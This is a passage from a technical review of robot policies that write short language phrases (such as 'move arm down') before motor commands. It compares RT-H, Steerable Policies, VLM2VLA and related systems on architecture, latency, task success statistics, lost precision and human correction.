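The main test used Chinese chess, in which the pieces are flat discs that look similar and sit close together. AVP put the piece on the correct intersection in 59 of 72 moves, compared with 15 for π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model it builds on. The paper's headline gain of 37 percentage points is an average over the scores for choosing the correct arm, picking up the piece and placing it. AVP took 0.27 seconds per instruction, and π0.5 took 0.16.

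Guo and colleagues also trained both policies only on moves that passed through a fixed point off the board, then tested them on 50 direct moves between squares. AVP placed 60 per cent of the pieces correctly, while π0.5 placed none correctly. This suggests that a clear target helps the policy recombine movements it has learned separately.

The contribution of a box looks smaller in a comparison of different marks. The robot placed 64 per cent of the chess pieces correctly without any mark, 68 per cent with a box, 70 per cent with the background masked, and 78 per cent when the mark from the previous step stayed visible. Some of AVP's large lead over π0.5 may therefore come from other parts of its design or training.

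A box drawn on the image shows a person which of thirty similar discs the robot will pick up more clearly than any short phrase could. It shows less about how the arm will get there, whether it will grasp from above or from the side, and how fast it will move. The marks also depend on accurate calibration between camera and arm, so they can end up in the wrong place if the camera is knocked. Chen and colleagues' interface shows that people can supply locations by clicking. Without such an interface, a location written as "[126, 64]" is hardly more readable than a motor command.

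### Continuous values between the stages

A policy can also pass a vector of continuous values from one stage to the next instead of a phrase. The vector can preserve small differences in speed or angle that a phrase would lose. Belkhale and colleagues say that earlier methods that learned vectors to describe short sequences of actions generally improved performance but were often computationally complex and sensitive to their settings.

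Vectors are harder for a person to read than codes, because there is no fixed list to look them up in. A developer could train another network to translate each vector into words, but its description could be wrong even when the robot is doing the right thing. Correcting the robot in words would also require translating them into a vector that the action stage can use.

### Matching the level to the task

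Before changing the phrases, a developer should check which stage is limiting the policy. A first indication comes from comparing the action error when the policy uses predicted phrases with the error when it uses labelled ones, as in RT-H. A large gap suggests that the problem is in the phrase stage, which may need coarser phrases or more data. If the error stays high even with labelled phrases, the phrases may be too coarse, or the action stage may not be using them.

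The spread of actions under each phrase then helps show which phrases could use more detail. Adding detail to all of them seldom makes sense. When closing a jar, for example, speed may matter only as the lid approaches the rim. A labeller could use the recorded speed to add "slowly" to "move arm down" and leave the other phrases unchanged. The angle of a grasp fits better in a longer phrase, such as STEER's "grasp pink cup from the side", which spares the person a series of small rotations.

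The Steerable Policies results suggest a starting point for other cases:

- For familiar objects and routine steps, use subtasks. They need few commands and are easy to read.
- For spatial relations, unusual reaches and small adjustments, use language motions.
- For objects that the policy doesn't know by name, or several that look alike, use points or boxes, and display them on the image for anyone supervising the robot.

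A policy trained on several command styles can switch between them during a task. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the table was cluttered, so Gemini used a point to bring the gripper above a banana, then switched to "grasp the banana". A command can also combine styles, such as "move left" followed by the object's name and its position in the image. Combined commands suit precise work under supervision, because the supervisor can read the direction while the policy gets the exact location.

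None of this helps if the demonstrations are too uniform. Chen and colleagues say that their approach can't easily be applied to LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task follow nearly the same path from nearly the same starting position. In such data, the image and the task already determine the movement, so the network can learn to predict it with little use of the phrase. A developer can check by counting how many different phrases follow similar images within each task. If there is almost always only one, the developer needs more varied demonstrations, because finer wording will make little difference.

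## Training and running a policy that writes a phrase before it acts

Once every time step has a phrase, a developer has to decide how to connect the phrase stage to the action stage. RT-H queries one model twice. Other policies output the phrase and the action in a single answer, use a separate model for each stage, or write everything, including the motor command, as ordinary text. This choice affects how quickly the robot can act and how easily the action stage can bypass the phrase.

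We can compare them using an invented example. The instruction is "close the pistachio jar", the gripper holds the lid a few centimetres above the rim, and the arm needs to move down.

### One model, two queries

RT-H first sends the model the camera image with the prompt "What skill should the robot do to close the pistachio jar?", and the model outputs "move arm down". The second prompt begins "What action should the robot do", repeats the task and adds "with current skill: move arm down". The model then outputs the eight numbers of the motor command.

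The phrase is now part of the model's input. RT-H's encoder processes the image and the prompt, and its decoder generates the answer one token at a time. The encoder can therefore relate the phrase to the image and the instruction before the decoder produces the first number.

Belkhale and colleagues started from a pretrained PaLI-X model and kept its image encoder fixed during training. They used batches of 1,024 samples. On average, half of each batch came from the original pretraining data, a quarter were phrase queries and a quarter were action queries. They chose this mixture so that both stages could draw on what the model had learned from the web.

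In training, the second prompt contains the labeller's phrase, which fits the recorded action, so the action stage is never trained on wrong phrases. When the robot runs, the prompt contains the model's own phrase, which may be wrong. This difference may be one reason why, as Belkhale and colleagues observed, repeated phrase errors could confuse the action stage and make the arm oscillate in situations where a flat policy might not.

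### One query, one longer answer

A variant called RT-H-Joint uses one prompt to get both the skill and the action. In the jar example, the answer would start with "skill: move arm down, action:" and continue with the eight numbers. The decoder generates each token from the encoded input and the tokens it has already written, so the numbers can still depend on the phrase. But the encoder processes the image and the instruction before the decoder writes the phrase, so the phrase can't affect how they are encoded.

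Belkhale and colleagues compared the two designs by the mean squared error of their predicted actions on validation data.

| Data | RT-2 (flat) | RT-H-Joint | RT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler kitchen tasks | 30.2 | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| More varied tasks | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

RT-H's error was 15 to 18 per cent lower than RT-2's, and RT-H-Joint's was 7 to 8 per cent lower. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that passing the phrase through the encoder may explain the difference between RT-H and RT-H-Joint. On the robot, the two did about equally well.

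Zawalski and colleagues built their motion labeller for a policy called embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT). ECoT also writes text and action in one sequence, but it writes more levels of text before the action: a plan for the task, the current subtask, a motion phrase, and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image. The action can depend on any of this text, as well as on the image and the instruction, and not only on the motion phrase.

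The extra text can help a policy keep track of a task without making its movements accurate. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked several policies to put an eggplant in a pan and then lift a fish. OpenVLA, the flat policy that ECoT builds on, often put the eggplant in the pan but didn't try to lift the fish. ECoT usually wrote a plan for both steps but carried them out less accurately.

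### Separate models for the phrase and the action

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, one model, the embodied reasoner, chooses commands, and another, the low-level policy, moves the arm. The reasoner receives the image and a task, such as "close the pistachio jar". It writes a short rationale, then a command such as "move down". The low-level policy receives the image and the command, but not the task or the rationale. It follows the command for five steps before the reasoner runs again.

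Chen and colleagues trained the two models separately. The reasoner learned to produce the rationale and command from the task and the image, while the low-level policy learned to produce actions from the command and the image. They expected this separation to stop the low-level policy from learning accidental links between a task and particular movements. Their system outperformed ECoT with the same demonstrations and model architecture, but it also had a wider choice of commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the task from the low-level policy.

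Separate models are also easier to replace. When Chen and colleagues replaced the trained reasoner with Gemini, the low-level policy needed no further training because it received the same kinds of command. Gemini chose a new command every 20 steps.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Policy*, add a symbolic planner. In the version that uses the VLA π0.5, the system works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and lists the relevant facts, such as whether a drawer is open, along with the goal.
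2. The planner searches for the shortest sequence of skills that leads to the goal. It works from a hand-written description of what each skill requires and changes.
3. A template turns the current skill into an instruction, such as "grasp the blue cube and lift it".
4. π0.5 computes the movement from this instruction, the camera images and the robot's state.
5. A vision-language model periodically checks the result and decides whether to continue, move on to the next skill or make a new plan.

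These instructions name objects, so they are subtasks. In the jar example, π0.5 might receive "place the lid on the jar" and would have to infer the downward movement.

One real-robot task was to spell a word with letter blocks. When the word differed from the one in the standard test, a π0.5 model trained on whole-task instructions often spelled the demonstrated word or put the letters in another wrong order. It completed none of the scored steps in ten attempts. The version with phase instructions completed 60 per cent of the steps and spelled the whole word in four of ten attempts.

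Some of that gain must come from the planner. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read the word or infer it from an object on the table, so π0.5 only had to move one letter at a time. In simulation, phase instructions raised π0.5's success rate from 1 to 26 per cent on a task that involved pushing five blocks to their targets, but lowered it from 40 to 16 per cent on a task with a drawer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may have had trouble following a series of dependent instructions without a point marking each target.

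### Text from the instruction to the motor command

Hancock and colleagues' policy, VLM2VLA, uses one model to write subtasks, motion plans and motor commands, all as text. In the jar example, it would first list the subtasks, such as "lower lid to jar". It would then use the image and this subtask to write a motion plan, such as "move primarily downward". A third query with the image, the subtask and the plan would produce a motor command such as "0.0, 0.0, -0.045, 0", which means 4.5 cm down with the gripper closed.

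With $s$ for the subtask and $m$ for the motion plan, and the other symbols as in RT-H's formula, the three queries correspond to three factors:

$$p(a, m, s \mid o, g) = p(s \mid o, g)\,p(m \mid s, o)\,p(a \mid m, s, o)$$

The instruction $g$ appears only in the first factor, so the later queries depend on the task only through the subtask. VLM2VLA writes the whole list of subtasks from the first image and doesn't revise it. After each round of movement, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the before and after images and decides whether to retry the subtask or go on to the next one.

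Because their model writes actions as text, Hancock and colleagues could use low-rank adaptation, a lighter form of training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained without web data, yet the model kept over 85 per cent of its original performance on visual question answering tests. Labelling the demonstrations with Gemini cost about $900, and the final training run took about 300 GPU hours.

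The team also trained a version that replaced the digits in each action with ten rarely used tokens. It answered questions about images about as well, so the training method probably accounts for most of the preserved knowledge. But when the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who didn't appear in the robot data, the version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60 per cent of 30 attempts and the version with rare tokens in 30 per cent. Ordinary digits seem to help the model use its general knowledge when it controls the arm.

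Early versions of VLM2VLA often wrote a sensible motion plan followed by an action that barely moved the arm. A person reading only the plans would not have noticed the fault. Hancock and colleagues fixed it by merging the small recorded steps in the training data into larger ones of up to about 5 cm.

A general model can now produce numeric actions without any robot training. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the camera images, the end effector's state and a history of its own actions, and had it output up to four small movements at a time. In 50 simulated episodes per task, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time at block pushing, compared with 86 per cent for Atomic Policy's best version. On the drawer task, which needs precise grasps and timely control, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time and Atomic Policy 60 per cent.

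### How the action stage can bypass the phrase

| System | Text available when computing the action | Includes the original instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H | instruction and motion phrase | yes |
| RT-H-Joint | instruction and motion phrase | yes |
| ECoT | instruction, plan, subtask, motion phrase and positions | yes |
| Steerable Policies | current command | no |
| Atomic Policy with π0.5 | current phase instruction | no |
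| VLM2VLA | subtask and motion plan | no |

As with Hi Robot, hiding the instruction from the action stage makes the phrase harder to ignore but leaves no fallback if the phrase is wrong. The action stage can still infer the movement from the image, since a lid held just above a jar suggests a downward movement whatever the command is.

VLM2VLA's action query includes the subtask, and a subtask such as "lower lid to jar" already implies the direction. The model could therefore ignore the motion plan, "move primarily downward", and still produce the right action. Hiding the instruction does more to make the model use the subtask than to make it use the motion plan.

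Withholding the instruction from the action stage may suit a robot under close supervision, because a policy that depends on its commands should be easier to correct. A robot working alone may do better if its action stage receives the instruction.

### Delay and stale phrases

RT-H must generate the phrase before it starts its action query, so running both queries at every step doubles the inference time. This hardly matters with a small model, but the RT-2 model of RT-H's size could already produce only one to three actions a second with a single query.

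Belkhale and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the delay from querying the model twice per step. The first is to train the phrase stage to predict the next step's phrase instead of the current one. At each step, the model can then compute the action using the phrase from the previous step and predict the next phrase in the same batch, which takes almost no longer than running a flat policy. The second is to refresh the phrase only once every $H$ steps, which reduces the average time per step from twice the query time to $1 + 1/H$ times the query time.

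An example shows what each method does to the phrase. Suppose a query takes 0.4 seconds, whether it runs alone or in a batch of two, and the robot uses a new image for each step. The lid touches the rim 0.5 seconds after the first image, so the phrase should then change from "move arm down" to "rotate arm right".

| Method | Actions per second | Time from contact to first action computed with "rotate arm right" |
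|---|---|---|
| Two queries in sequence | 1.25 | 1.1 s |
| Phrase one step ahead, change predicted in time | 2.5 | 0.7 s |
| Phrase one step ahead, change missed at first | 2.5 | 1.1 s |
| Phrase refreshed every four steps | 2 | 2.3 s |

Suppose, for instance, that a policy runs two queries in sequence and contact occurs at 0.5 seconds. The first image after contact comes at 0.8 seconds, the new phrase at 1.2 and the new action at 1.6, 1.1 seconds after contact. A flat policy would produce an action from the same image 0.7 seconds after contact.

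The last row is the worst case for a person watching the display, which could show "move arm down" for more than two seconds after the lid has reached the rim. The action stage keeps receiving new images during that time. If that stage relies on the images, the arm may start to turn while the display still shows "down". If it follows the phrase, the arm keeps pressing the lid against the jar.

Belkhale and colleagues chose to predict each phrase one step ahead, because phrases often need to change at exact moments that updates at a fixed interval can miss. The developer must therefore shift the phrase labels by one step before training. If the display shows each new phrase as soon as the model produces it, the text runs one step ahead of the arm, or 0.4 seconds in the example. It's better to show the phrase when its action starts, and to log each action with the phrase used to generate it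 and the time of the image used to predict that phrase.

How long a phrase can safely stay in use depends on its level. "Move arm down" can become wrong within half a second, while "grasp the blue cube" stays right for the whole approach. Subtask phrases can therefore be checked less often, but a long interval can still leave an outdated phrase in use. On the real robot, Atomic Policy checked every 128 control steps, or about every 8.5 seconds if the steps ran at the 15 per second used for π0.5's actions. If the gripper dropped a cube just after a check, π0.5 could keep receiving the instruction to place it for most of that interval.

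VLM2VLA shows how slow generating text can be. Over 30 runs on an Nvidia A100 processor, Hancock and colleagues measured a median of 6.1 seconds to write a motion plan and an action, with a mean of 10.5 and a maximum of 48.8. The model had to try again in about a tenth of cases because its output was in the wrong format. These times don't include Gemini's check after each movement. The model writes each plan and the action that follows it from the same image, but an object may have moved by the time the arm starts. AVP, which predicts a mark on the image instead of text, needed well under a second, though the hardware may not be comparable.

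Another way to save time is to train the policy on written reasoning but not have it generate any when the robot runs. Chen and colleagues compared their system with two such policies, both variants of ECoT called ECoT-Lite. These policies may keep some of the performance benefit, but a supervisor has no phrase to read or correct.

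## Measuring task success and lost precision

A phrase stage adds delay and a second prediction that can go wrong, so developers need to measure whether a policy with a phrase stage completes fewer tasks than a flat policy trained on the same data. They also need to measure how much of the movement the phrase leaves unspecified. Task success doesn't capture this, because an arm may set the lid on the jar every time even though a supervisor can't tell from its phrase, "move arm down", exactly where the lid will land.

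### RT-H against RT-2

In 2024, Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-H and a flat RT-2 on the same 100,000 demonstrations, starting from the same type of pretrained model. They tested both on eight tasks chosen because they need complex sequences of movements and high precision, including opening and closing a pistachio jar, placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl and pulling a napkin from a dispenser. Each policy attempted each task ten times. RT-H succeeded in about 40 per cent of its attempts (32 of 80) and RT-2 in about 25 per cent (20 of 80).

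To see how much luck could contribute, we can divide the gap by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675 \times \left(\frac{1}{80} + \frac{1}{80}\right)}} \approx 2.0$$

Here 0.325 is the success rate of the two policies combined, and 0.675 is their failure rate. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent with the usual correction for small counts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The phrase stage is therefore unlikely to have lowered success on these tasks, but the true gain could be trivial or very large.

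An experimenter needs about 150 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points at these success rates. With 80 attempts per policy, the chance is about 50%. Ten attempts per policy on a single task show very little. If one policy fails all ten, the other must succeed at least five times before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

The success rate can also vary between training runs of the same policy, and more trials with one trained copy don't measure that variation.

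RT-H had a higher success rate than RT-2 on six of the eight tasks and never succeeded on the other two. RT-2 succeeded at least once on only four tasks. Belkhale and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got, which helps to locate the failures. When standing a bowl upright, RT-H picked up the bowl in half of its attempts and RT-2 in a fifth, but RT-H then struggled to rotate it. When moving a bowl away from the cereal dispenser, RT-H had trouble grasping the thin rim. RT-H-Joint, the variant that outputs the phrase and action in one answer, grasped the rim much more reliably. Overall success rates don't show these differences between stages, which matter when a task depends on one difficult grasp.

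### Unseen objects and prediction error

The team also trained both policies on only the simpler kitchen data and tested them on picking and moving objects absent from that data, such as pears and coconut water. Across 50 scenarios, RT-H succeeded in 65 per cent of cases and RT-2 in 55 per cent. If each policy attempted all 50, the difference is about five successes and $z$ is about 1. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much roughly three times in ten. The result agrees with the main experiment but adds little evidence.

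Errors on validation data are less noisy because a team can calculate them over many recorded steps without moving a robot. RT-H's mean squared error was 18 per cent lower than RT-2's on the kitchen tasks and 15 per cent lower on the more varied ones. Belkhale and colleagues describe these reductions as roughly 20 per cent. Squaring makes the gaps look larger. The root mean square error, which better reflects the size of a typical mistake, was only 9 and 8 per cent lower, respectively.

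These figures are a better measure of whether the phrase helps a network imitate than of whether it helps a robot finish the task. A 1 cm error counts the same when the gripper is in mid-air as when the lid is about to touch the rim. Most steps in a demonstration can probably tolerate such an error, so a policy can lower its average error a good deal without improving at the moments that decide whether the task succeeds. A developer can correct for this by calculating the error separately for the last second before each grasp or release.

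### Newer comparisons

The most useful recent figures come from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, which trains a reasoner to choose commands for a separate low-level policy. The paper compares this system with two flat policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, with ECoT, and with the two ECoT-Lite variants that train on written reasoning but don't generate it. All used the same demonstrations. The published success rates correspond to 111 attempts per policy, with 44 on tasks like those in the training data (some made harder by similar colours) and 67 testing unusual positions, spatial relations or unfamiliar objects.

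| Policy | Successes on familiar tasks (of 44) | Successes on the other tasks (of 67) | Overall, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (flat) | 30 | 26 | 50.5 |
| π0.5 (flat) | 33 | 35 | 61.3 |
| ECoT-Lite, reasoning dropout | 30 | 37 | 60.4 |
| ECoT-Lite, reasoning pretraining | 34 | 43 | 69.4 |
| ECoT | 38 | 48 | 77.5 |
| Steerable, commands only | 30 | 44 | 66.7 |
| Steerable, rationale and commands (OpenVLA) | 37 | 57 | 84.6 |
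| Steerable, rationale and commands (π0.5) | 37 | 56 | 83.7 |

The closest match to RT-H's experiment is the "commands only" row, in which the first model outputs a command without writing a rationale. This policy's success rate was 16 percentage points higher than flat OpenVLA's, almost exactly RT-H's gain, with $z$ about 2.4. The whole improvement came from the less familiar tasks, as both policies succeeded 30 times on the familiar ones. The largest difference was on targets placed high up, where OpenVLA succeeded once in twelve attempts and the version with commands succeeded ten times.

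Adding the rationale raised success by another 18 points, so much of the full system's advantage over a flat policy comes from the text that explains the command. The full system's lead over ECoT is much less certain, at eight successes, or a $z$ of about 1.4.

This experiment doesn't isolate language motions, because the commands also included subtasks, points and gripper traces. The steerable system also has a second model of seven billion parameters. The eight rows add up to 888 attempts, but Chen and colleagues report a little over 650 across all their experiments. They probably took some of the baseline results from the earlier study that introduced the tasks. If so, small differences in the set-up could have affected the comparison.

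Their experiment with Gemini as the high-level model shows the effect of phrase type more clearly, because the prompts differed only in the command styles Gemini could use. On longer tasks, the robot completed an average of 84 per cent of the scored steps when Gemini could choose among command styles, and 64 per cent when it could use only subtasks. A flat OpenVLA completed 48 per cent.

*VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) held more of the design fixed. It compared three kinds of policy built from the same pretrained components: a flat one, one in which a single model plans and acts, and one with separate models for planning and acting. The planning parts had similar numbers of parameters, and all three kinds used the same demonstrations. The policies with separate models generally matched or beat the others, but were slower to train and run. Plans made of image positions or predicted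 images generally worked better than plans in words.

The written plans in this study had eight fields for every time step, including the task, the subtask, the next movement and the reasons for both. Words may therefore have done worse partly because the text was long, and a four-word motion phrase might do better. Gao and colleagues also found that on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, computing the right movement was harder than planning, whichever form the plan took. For RT-H, by contrast, Belkhale and colleagues think that predicting the phrase is often the bottleneck. Both can be true, since RT-H has to choose a new phrase at every step, while many LIBERO plans change only when a stage of the task is complete.

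Generating text can also lower success. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) added written reasoning to a policy that generated both text and actions one token at a time. Its success rate on LIBERO fell from 85.5 to 81.3 per cent, and the policy took four times as long to respond. The drop is very unlikely to be chance if this test used 50 attempts on each of 40 tasks, as the paper's main results did. The team then changed the decoder to compute all the action values together while still writing text one token at a time. With this change and further training that rewarded completed tasks, the policy reached 97.0 per cent.

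Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to generating text and actions with the same token-by-token process. RT-H-Joint also does this, but it had a lower validation error than RT-2, so the problem doesn't always occur. However, RT-H-Joint generates only a few words before the action, while DeepThinkVLA's reasoning is much longer.

Two studies from June 2026 raise the question of whether the intermediate step has to be in words. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) removed parts of a policy that alternates between written reasoning and predicted images. On five real tasks with a two-armed robot, neither text-only subtask planning nor image prediction alone matched the combination. In *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), the policy first predicts a plan made of action codes, which people can't read, and then predicts the codes that the robot executes. Its best version reached 97.9 per cent on LIBERO. The paper attributes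 the benefit to training the network on the future structure of the task before it produces an immediate movement.

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the words themselves caused the improvement. In RT-H's own tests, replacing the phrases with numbers made performance much worse, but replacing them with clusters of similar actions worked almost as well as the phrases. A plan made of action codes can provide some of the same structure without a vocabulary of directions.

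### Tasks with tight tolerances

Most of these tests leave a lot of room for error. A mushroom can land anywhere in a pot, and a spoon can lie at many angles on a towel. By contrast, pushing a plug into a socket leaves almost no room for error.

*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) examined five tasks in which contact matters, including plug insertion with an alignment tolerance below a millimetre. It separates precision failures, in which the policy can't produce the small corrective movements the task needs, from force failures, in which the policy handles contact poorly. The paper presents two remedies, neither of which uses language phrases. Changing the noise schedule during training raised success by up to 20 percentage points, and adding force readings as an input raised it by up to 22.5.

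No published experiment seems to compare a flat policy with one that predicts motion phrases on work this fine. Ordinary motion phrases might not help much. A half-millimetre correction would probably fall below the labeller's threshold, so the label would describe some larger movement or be "stop". The phrases also leave out force, so "move arm down" is correct whether the plug is sliding into the socket or jammed against its edge.

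One experiment measures the effect of removing exact sizes from descriptions. It uses *LaLa-World* (2026), a world model, which is a network that predicts the result of a possible action. A planner samples candidate movements as numbers and describes them in words. The model predicts the outcome of each description, and the planner chooses the most promising candidate. The experiment compared descriptions that gave exact magnitudes with descriptions that gave one of three levels of size. The simulator executed the chosen numbers in both cases, so only the descriptions differed.

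Planning still worked in several domains with the three levels, but success fell on some tasks because the planner can't choose between movements that have the same description. If movements of 2 cm and 3 cm are described the same way, the model predicts the same result for both. RT-H's phrases have fewer than three levels of size, but its action stage has an advantage over this planner because it uses the image to compute the movement and doesn't have to rank options by their descriptions.

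### How much a phrase can specify

A count of bits gives a first idea of how much a motion phrase leaves out. A choice among 256 equally likely phrases, RT-H's approximate number in active use, carries

$$\log_2 256 = 8 \text{ bits.}$$

A motor command with seven dimensions of 256 bins each has a nominal capacity of

$$7 \times \log_2 256 = 56 \text{ bits.}$$

There are about 72 quadrillion possible commands, so each phrase would have to cover an average of 281 trillion of them. Using all 2,500 phrases wouldn't change much, since each phrase would still carry at most 11.3 bits on average.

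The 48-bit difference compares the two formats. It greatly overstates how much useful information is missing, for several reasons.

Robots don't use all bins equally. Most movements are small, so the bins near zero appear far more often than those at the ends. If the values on one axis follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ bins, that axis carries about

$$H \approx \log_2\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

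With an invented standard deviation of ten bins, the result is 5.4 bits instead of 8. (Phrases don't appear equally often either, so they also carry less than their maximum.)

The dimensions also depend on one another. An arm reaching down to a lid may tilt its gripper predictably, so the tilt adds little information once the downward movement is known. The image and the instruction supply much of the remaining information. For example, someone who can see that the lid is directly over the jar doesn't need a phrase to specify that the arm should move down.

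Finally, a phrase can omit some of a command's detail without losing anything important. That detail may record a tremor in the operator's hand, or a choice between two paths that work equally well.

A developer needs to know how much uncertainty that affects the task remains once the phrase, the image and the instruction are known. This is much harder to calculate than 56 minus 8, and it changes during a movement. "Move arm forward" may omit nothing that matters when the gripper is half a metre from a jar, but almost everything that matters at 1 cm.

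### The same phrase in different scenes

A reader can't tell from an RT-H phrase such as "move arm down" whether the movement will be short or long. In the validation data, the average vertical movement for that phrase is 8.1, with a standard deviation of 9.0, while "move arm right" has a mean of 6.9 and a standard deviation of 7.3. The labeller uses these phrases only when the arm moves in the named direction, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies many short movements and some very long ones.

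The labels also specify direction only loosely. During steps labelled "move arm down", the typical horizontal movement is about two-fifths of the typical vertical movement, assuming that the three position axes share a scale. Rotation varies too, with standard deviations of 8 to 10.5 around the three axes. Much of this variation is presumably deliberate. In one of Belkhale and colleagues' examples, "move arm left" moves a lid exactly far enough to latch onto the jar.

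The steerable policies' habit of heading for an object when told to "move left" shows the same dependence on context. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy draws on every reasonable task that would involve moving in that direction. In RT-H's notation, their explanation amounts to

$$p(a \mid o, z) = \sum_g p(g \mid o, z)\,p(a \mid o, g, z)$$

Without the task $g$, the policy behaves as if it assigned a weight to every task that fits the image and the phrase. If only one object is on the left, nearly all the weight goes to reaching for it, while a second object there would split the weight between the two. RT-H's action stage receives the actual task, but the speed and path still depend on the scene.

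A phrase can also lose its usual effect on a policy when the scene is missing. Lin and colleagues gave a conventionally trained VLA pairs of opposite instructions. With matching images, the two sets of movements were clearly distinct, with a separation score of 0.55. The score fell to nearly zero without images and to 0.05 with images from an unrelated moment in the same scene. The words "left" and "right" had little effect of their own on this policy, which had learned them together with the scenes in which each usually occurred.

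A supervisor's experience with a phrase in one setting may therefore not transfer to another. A supervisor who has watched "move arm forward" produce gentle approaches to a napkin dispenser may not expect the same phrase to produce a faster movement near a jar.

### When the phrase is wrong

A flat policy can choose a bad movement, but not because of a wrong intermediate phrase, since it doesn't use one. Repeated phrase errors can produce the oscillation seen in RT-H. Suppose, for example, that the lid is 1 cm to the right of the jar and each sideways step moves it 1 cm. RT-H predicts phrases one step ahead, so while the arm makes its last step left, the phrase stage should already output "move arm down". If it outputs "move arm left" again and the action stage follows it, the lid ends up 1 cm too far to the left. If the phrase stage then predicts "move arm right" for one step too many, the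 lid passes the jar again. The arm can continue like this until the attempt runs out of time.

A single wrong phrase does less harm than an error that recurs in similar scenes, because the next image shows the new position and the phrase stage can choose again. Phrase accuracy on validation data is therefore a poor guide to task success. Two phrase stages may both be right 95 per cent of the time, but if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always misses the moment to descend, only the first will close many jars. Developers should look for repeated phrases and rapid reversals in recordings of failed attempts.

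Longer text can do more damage because it may name the wrong object or goal. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA corrupted instructions on part of LIBERO, then replaced its reasoning with the reasoning the model produced for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Because the text influences the goal this much, incorrect text can also make a capable action stage pursue the wrong goal.

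### What the action stage restores

The bit calculation considers only the phrase, but RT-H's action stage also receives the image and the instruction, the same inputs a flat policy receives. It can therefore produce any movement a flat policy could, with the same 256 bins per dimension. If the phrase had forced the robot to discard detail, RT-H would probably have predicted actions less accurately than RT-2, but its validation error was lower.

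The reply is weaker for policies whose action stage doesn't receive the instruction. That stage can still recover speed, angle and distance from the image, but not always the purpose. If the scene has two jars and one lid, the image doesn't show which jar the user wants closed, so the phrase has to specify the jar.

Hancock and colleagues deliberately limited their motion plans to directions, such as "move down and slightly forward", because vision-language models reason well about descriptions of that kind. The numeric commands that follow add the distances. A person who knows the axes can read these commands more easily than a row of bin numbers, but still has to judge whether a distance is right for the scene.

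In most systems, the restored detail appears only in the motor command, which people can't readily interpret. The phrase "move arm down" is the same whether the lid will land squarely on the rim or a centimetre to the side, though the action stage may have computed the difference correctly. With a phrase stage, the robot can therefore be as precise as before while the person watching gets only a coarse account of the movement.

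### Testing precision directly

Success rates are a coarse measure of precision, because a lid that lands 1 mm from the centre counts the same as one that barely catches the rim. It's better to record the distance between the lid and its intended position at release, along with the tilt and the delay between contact and the next movement. A developer can then compare these values between a flat policy and one with a phrase stage, both trained on the same demonstrations.

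Such measurements also need fewer attempts. Suppose the position error has a standard deviation of 3 mm and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2 mm difference between the two policies' average errors. About 35 attempts per policy would be enough, compared with about 150 to detect the difference in success rate between RT-H and RT-2. The developer should include failed attempts where the lid came down beside the jar, since leaving them out would make the less accurate policy look better than it is.

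Measuring how much information the phrase gives a reader requires a different test. One option is to show one group of people a camera image and the instruction, and show a second group the same things plus the phrase. Both groups mark where they think the gripper will be one second later, and their error is the distance from its actual position. If the phrase reduces the average error from 6 cm to 3 cm, it gives people useful information about the direction, but they still can't check whether a lid will meet a rim that allows an error of 5 mm.

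## Correcting the robot with phrases and training on the corrections

Suppose the display shows "move arm left" while the lid is already over the jar. A supervisor can replace the phrase and let the policy control the arm as it carries out the new one. They can also save the correction as a training example, so that the robot needs less help next time.

### A live correction, step by step

RT-H's procedure needs only a keyboard or a microphone. For the jar, it might go like this:

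1. The display shows the predicted phrase, "move arm left".
2. The operator sees that the lid is above the rim and presses a key to enter correction mode.
3. They type "move arm down" or press a hotkey for it.
4. RT-H passes this phrase to the action stage in place of its own.
5. At fixed intervals, the system asks the operator whether to keep the phrase, enter another or leave correction mode.
6. Once they leave, RT-H goes back to predicting its own phrases.

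The operator chooses the direction, while the action stage still sets the speed, path and gripper tilt. The interval in step 5 limits how finely the operator can work. If the phrase can change once a second and the arm moves at 3 cm a second, each phrase moves the lid about 3 cm unless the action stage slows the arm.

In 2024, Belkhale and colleagues had a person correct RT-H in this way on the eight tasks of their main comparison. Without corrections, RT-H had succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. With them, its success rate was very high even on the most precise tasks, and the paper calls it near perfect. In many tasks only one or two stages went wrong, so a few phrases were often enough. The person could see the scene and decide when to step in, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what a better phrase stage could achieve with the same action stage.

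RT-H also followed phrases that were unusual for the task. When pulling a napkin from its dispenser, it responded correctly to "right and down" and to "up and backward", both of which get the napkin out. It also moved the arm away from the jar on request during "close pistachio jar", although the demonstrations of that task rarely include such a movement. On four tasks absent from the training data, such as unstacking cups and wiping a table with a sponge, RT-H did the picking up unaided and finished with a few well-timed corrections. These are selected examples without success rates, so they establish that the action stage can follow unusual phrases but not how often it does. (Whether an obeyed correction proves that the phrase drives the movement in ordinary runs is a separate question.)

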